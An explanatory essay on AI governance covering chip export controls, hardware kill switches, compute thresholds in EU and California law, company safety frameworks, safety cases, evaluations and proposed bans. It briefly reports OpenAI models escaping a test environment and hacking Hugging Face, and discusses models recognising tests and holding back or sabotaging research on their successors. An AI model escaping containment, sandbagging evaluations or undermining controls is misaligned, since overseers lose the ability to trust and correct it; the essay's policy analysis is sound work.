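Current limits on computing power are mainly export controls. The United States restricts the sale of the fastest AI chips to certain countries, and a developer without enough chips can't do a larger training run, however well it argues. But the controls depend on law enforcement, because smuggled chips work just as well. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

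The Chip Security Act would help officials find such chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted, such as inspections or location signals. By early December, supporters were still trying to add the bill to the annual defence act, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had come out in favour. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the location checks, stresses that they would confirm only a chip's approximate region and are not kill switches. Officials would learn of a breach, but the chip would keep running.

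The dispute over this bill is also an example of information capture. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. To learn whether a physical control can be built, lawmakers may have to rely on the companies it would restrict.

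Controls in chips that would block forbidden uses are mostly still proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip and could, for example, limit the total computing power spent on training a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such devices conceptual and recommends work on simpler licensing schemes in the meantime. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, and several independent parties might have to approve the chip's use.

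*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rates the feasibility of each. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still described the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from. The paper proposes slowing a chip by degrees, using circuits that the AI model running on it cannot access. Export controls can't do this because they restrict who gets a fast chip, not what the chip does afterwards.

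### Costs, copies and keyholders

New hardware also takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no built-in guarantees. Similarly, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), switching off the developer's data centre does not affect copies elsewhere. Hardware controls are therefore likely to work best on systems that need large numbers of new chips in known places.

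The more people depend on an AI system, the harder it becomes to switch off. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. A company whose system runs hospital scheduling can truthfully say that stopping it would harm patients, and the owner of 10,000 driverless cars can say that stopping them would strand passengers. Even when the FDA asked AECL to recommend against routine use of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the agency made an exception for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk.

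Narrower switches would weaken that argument. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that an operator might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and that broader actions tend to do more collateral damage. It also points to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Refinery engineers can define many of those conditions in advance as a pressure or a temperature. It is much less clear what to measure in an AI system, so a person may have to judge whether the danger justifies a shutdown.

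Whoever holds the switch could also misuse it. A government that can stop dangerous AI systems might also be able to stop those used by a newspaper or a rival country. Requiring several independent parties to approve a shutdown would make this harder, but as the table shows, it would also make it easier for a dangerous system to keep running. One compromise is to let any one party order a short pause but require several to agree before it becomes permanent. The value of this compromise would depend on how much harm a short pause does.

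Finally, engineers may use AI to design or maintain the controls. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. If an AI system writes that software, or the firmware of a chip's guard processor, the people who install the control may have to trust the system's account of how it works. An error in that account could disable the barrier before anyone tries to use it. Keeping the final barrier simple enough for people to inspect and test without AI help would reduce this risk, though it would rule out some more flexible designs.

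## Which AI rules depend on argument today

Few of the AI rules in force in December 2026 rely on hardware barriers. Most require developers to publish, test or report certain things, and they usually apply to developers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Counting the computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks. A common estimate of the count is:

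Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, just over it. A good advocate can do little to change the number of operations, although the regulator starts from the company's own records.

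Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold, but it may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the model stays covered if the Commission is unconvinced. Still, this is a threshold with waivers, which in the earlier example soon became worse than the threshold alone as advocates improved. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, so critics can argue for covering such models.

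California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations and has no similar waiver. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the heaviest duties fall only on developers that, combined with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue and computing power are both fairly easy to check.

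Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research group, compares it to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which could as well have been 66, but still considers thresholds useful. A more serious problem is that the threshold can go out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, as California's count does. A reply to the post suggests that the largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold.

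SB 53 covers any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, but its duties for each new frontier model don't apply to models below that threshold. Those models are exempt without anyone having to persuade an official. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, which would put it below the threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions annually and can recommend changes, so companies and their critics can argue about them every year.

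Some developers would rather measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. How well a company "understands" its model is also much more open to argument than a loss figure.

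### Holding companies to their own words

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it mostly lets them choose what to put in it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Outsiders can easily check some of these promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to. Outsiders can check that promise by seeing whether the documents exist, but a promise to apply "adequate" safeguards is much harder to check.

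SB 53's definition of an incident excluded a case that many people would expect it to cover. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under one of the law's definitions, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

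*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted a stronger version of a law it had opposed. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A precise definition had settled the reporting question quickly, but the dispute over OpenAI's conduct went to court, where the quality of each side's lawyers may matter a great deal.

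Two days later, California published recommendations that would have the state, rather than companies, write some of the rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, and the company would probably dispute their decision.

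### How a company decides that a model is dangerous

Company frameworks usually start from a capability threshold written in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make and use a biological weapon. They then choose tests as proxies for those abilities. In one kind of test, some novices simulate the key steps with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare their success rates.

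Someone still has to interpret the result of the comparison. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 12 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to 29. An advocate for release can cite this result as showing no reliable effect, while a critic can respond that the trial did not rule out a large one.

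When the evidence is inconclusive, a rule's default can decide the outcome. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold for biological and similar weapons. If the company had waited for proof, the same evidence would have led to weaker safeguards.

Nine months later, Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level AI researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but argued that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

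Companies can also change the framework. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. It also said that it could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from governments, and that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports, safety roadmaps and some outside review.

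Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found the change understandable and welcomed the reports, but he warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competition would be strong, and a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, though the company may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. Like the government that promised not to build levees, Anthropic found its promise less attractive as the time to keep it approached, and it could drop the promise without persuading a legislature or a court.

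In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This check depends on what the company's leaders believe, so a sufficiently persuasive colleague or AI system could weaken it.

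### One author making the case for safety

A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, because the model failed certain tests and those tests were good enough to bring out its full abilities. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that its monitoring would catch any dangerous behaviour. A reviewer looks for claims that are false or missing.

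Outside reviewers often depend on the company for the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR reports that it received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's own tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

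METR had closer access when it later assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert cannot check from the public version whether METR chose the right one.

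Other industries have long experience with safety cases, some of it bad. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had led the work on the fleet's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that this work had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, which had made the safety case a paperwork exercise.

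Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which is called confirmation bias. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter "risk cases" written by the people who operate the equipment. Some engineers now require authors to list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. Defenders of safety cases also point out that a fixed checklist works only for known hazards, and nobody has a complete list of hazards for a new kind of AI system.

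These replies have some force, but an author who chooses the defeaters can choose weak ones. A safety case without an opponent is much like consultancy in the AI debate experiments, so paying an independent team to attack it might help. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers accept a skilfully written safety case for an unsafe AI system. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in safety cases and varying how well the cases are written.

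### When the model has already done it

When an AI model passes a test of an ability, there is less room to argue that it lacks that ability. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The result would have refuted even a very well-argued case that the new models couldn't do this.

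The company could still argue about what the result means. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have stopped them. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities, but that category comes from OpenAI's own framework, and the report did not automatically restrict either model. If a law tied a restriction to this test, companies would have good reason to argue over the choice of network and the passing mark.

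When testers check a model for a dangerous ability, failures are weaker evidence than successes. If a model fails to break into a network in 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. It may also have recognised the test and held back. If it succeeds, it has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. A rule that restricts a model after a dangerous success therefore depends less on argument than one that approves a model because testers found nothing. The second kind still needs someone to argue that the testers tried hard enough. For dangers such as deception, recognising the test can distort either result, because the model may behave well as a performance or badly in response to an artificial situation.

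### Who may block a model, and on what evidence

The United States has already restricted an AI model without a clear test for doing so. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Soon afterwards, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the country had still not clearly settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. A persuasive company therefore has plenty of room to argue about both.

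OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power evaluators should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, whereas under Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The framework covers biological risk, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to block models that fell short of "high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That phrase sets a broad standard, so much would depend on the tests used to apply it.

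His November 2026 plan goes further. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists its five parts. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up.

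Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. Liability would add a second check, but "reasonable care" is another standard, so the argument that convinced the regulator might convince a jury too.

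The September essay that began this campaign divided the industry. Parekh says that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, backed it within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition encourages companies to cut corners but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than shows, that careful practice can make the risks very small. The November plan partly answers Karpf's objection because it would give the government more of the power, but the companies would still know the most about where to set its thresholds.

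### A fixed number of days

The waiting period leaves less to an official's judgement than any other part of Amodei's plan. He proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei says that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and that the company may lengthen the delay. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

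Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research on its successor would take up about 12 percent of the time until the next one arrives, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 50 to 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only when perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. In this example, the company would have to do its research with models at least two or three behind its best one. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its aims.

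Counting days is easy, as it was under the War Powers Resolution, but someone has to decide when the waiting period starts and what it forbids. A company could argue that a new model is not "significantly more capable" than the last, so no waiting period applies. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the new model do safety and security work. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably might qualify as safety work, even though it also makes the model more useful.

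In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose rules for drawing this line. Companies would log the purpose of each computing job, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If so, auditors could replace part of the argument with measurement, though people would still argue over the categories.

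AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system is more open to argument than its nine-month lag. Outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk. This would limit risk directly, whereas a nine-month-old model might still be dangerous. But the group concedes that the system would need more preparation and might be hard to run competently. If one company's experts were far more skilled than the assessors, the cruder lag might be safer.

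### Bans and red lines

A ban can spare officials from judging whether a particular system is safe enough. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligent AI, so regulators shouldn't have to wait for evidence that a specific system is dangerous.

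Much depends on the bill's definitions. A critic in *Reason* magazine argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, Congress might narrow the list of traits or prosecutors might enforce the law selectively, and companies could try to influence either decision. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would cover fewer useful systems, but officials would have to decide how much human involvement makes self-improvement lawful.

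Other proposals try to settle in advance when a ban could end. A Future of Life Institute statement, with more than 133,000 signatories by Rost's count, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The ban would stay in place by default, so people who want to proceed would have to win the argument. They could try to persuade scientists and the public, or dispute what counts as a consensus.

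Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI could be great. Supporters of a pause can answer that an international agreement would reduce the risk of authoritarian states getting ahead, but governments would need to check that others were complying. In a post, backslashN worries that inspectors who monitor only the largest data centres will miss powerful models if these need less computing power than expected.

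In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and many organisations backed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its suggestions included keeping AI out of nuclear command. That same week, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Opponents of such control fear it would be slow and rivals would ignore it.

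A red line against letting AI authorise a nuclear launch would leave much less to interpret than one against systems that humans cannot control. But even with a clear line, someone has to decide whether a country has crossed it. If each government makes that decision about itself, it will be in much the same position as the president's lawyers under the War Powers Resolution.

The table compares these rules and proposals across the six stages. People can argue about the wording of each rule or proposal, so the second column shows whom they would have to persuade. "Open" means a much better advocate could plausibly change the result at that stage. The ratings are rough judgements, because most of these rules are too new to have a record.

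| Rule or proposal | Who can rewrite it | Finding the facts | Applying the test | Deciding to act | Granting an override | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10^25 operations | Commission or EU legislature | Partly open | Mostly closed | Partly open | Open, with the burden on the developer | Developer |
| SB 53 threshold of 10^26 | State legislature | Partly open | Mostly closed | Open | Mostly closed | Developer |
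| SB 53 incident reports | State legislature | Partly open | Partly open | Open | Mostly closed | Developer |
| Company framework with a safety case | The company | Open | Open | Open | Open | The company |
| Capability test with no fixed consequence | The tester | Partly open | Partly open | Open | Not needed | Nobody has to act |
| US government power to stop a release | President or Congress | Partly open | Open | Open | Open | Developer, under orders |
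| Amodei's power to block training | Congress | Partly open | Open | Open | Not yet specified | Developer, under orders |
| Fixed wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress | Partly open | Partly open | Mostly closed | Not yet specified | Developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Partly open | Open | Partly open | Mostly closed without a new law | Developer, under threat of prosecution |
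| International red lines | Governments that sign | Open | Depends on the line | Open | Open if governments judge themselves | Each government |
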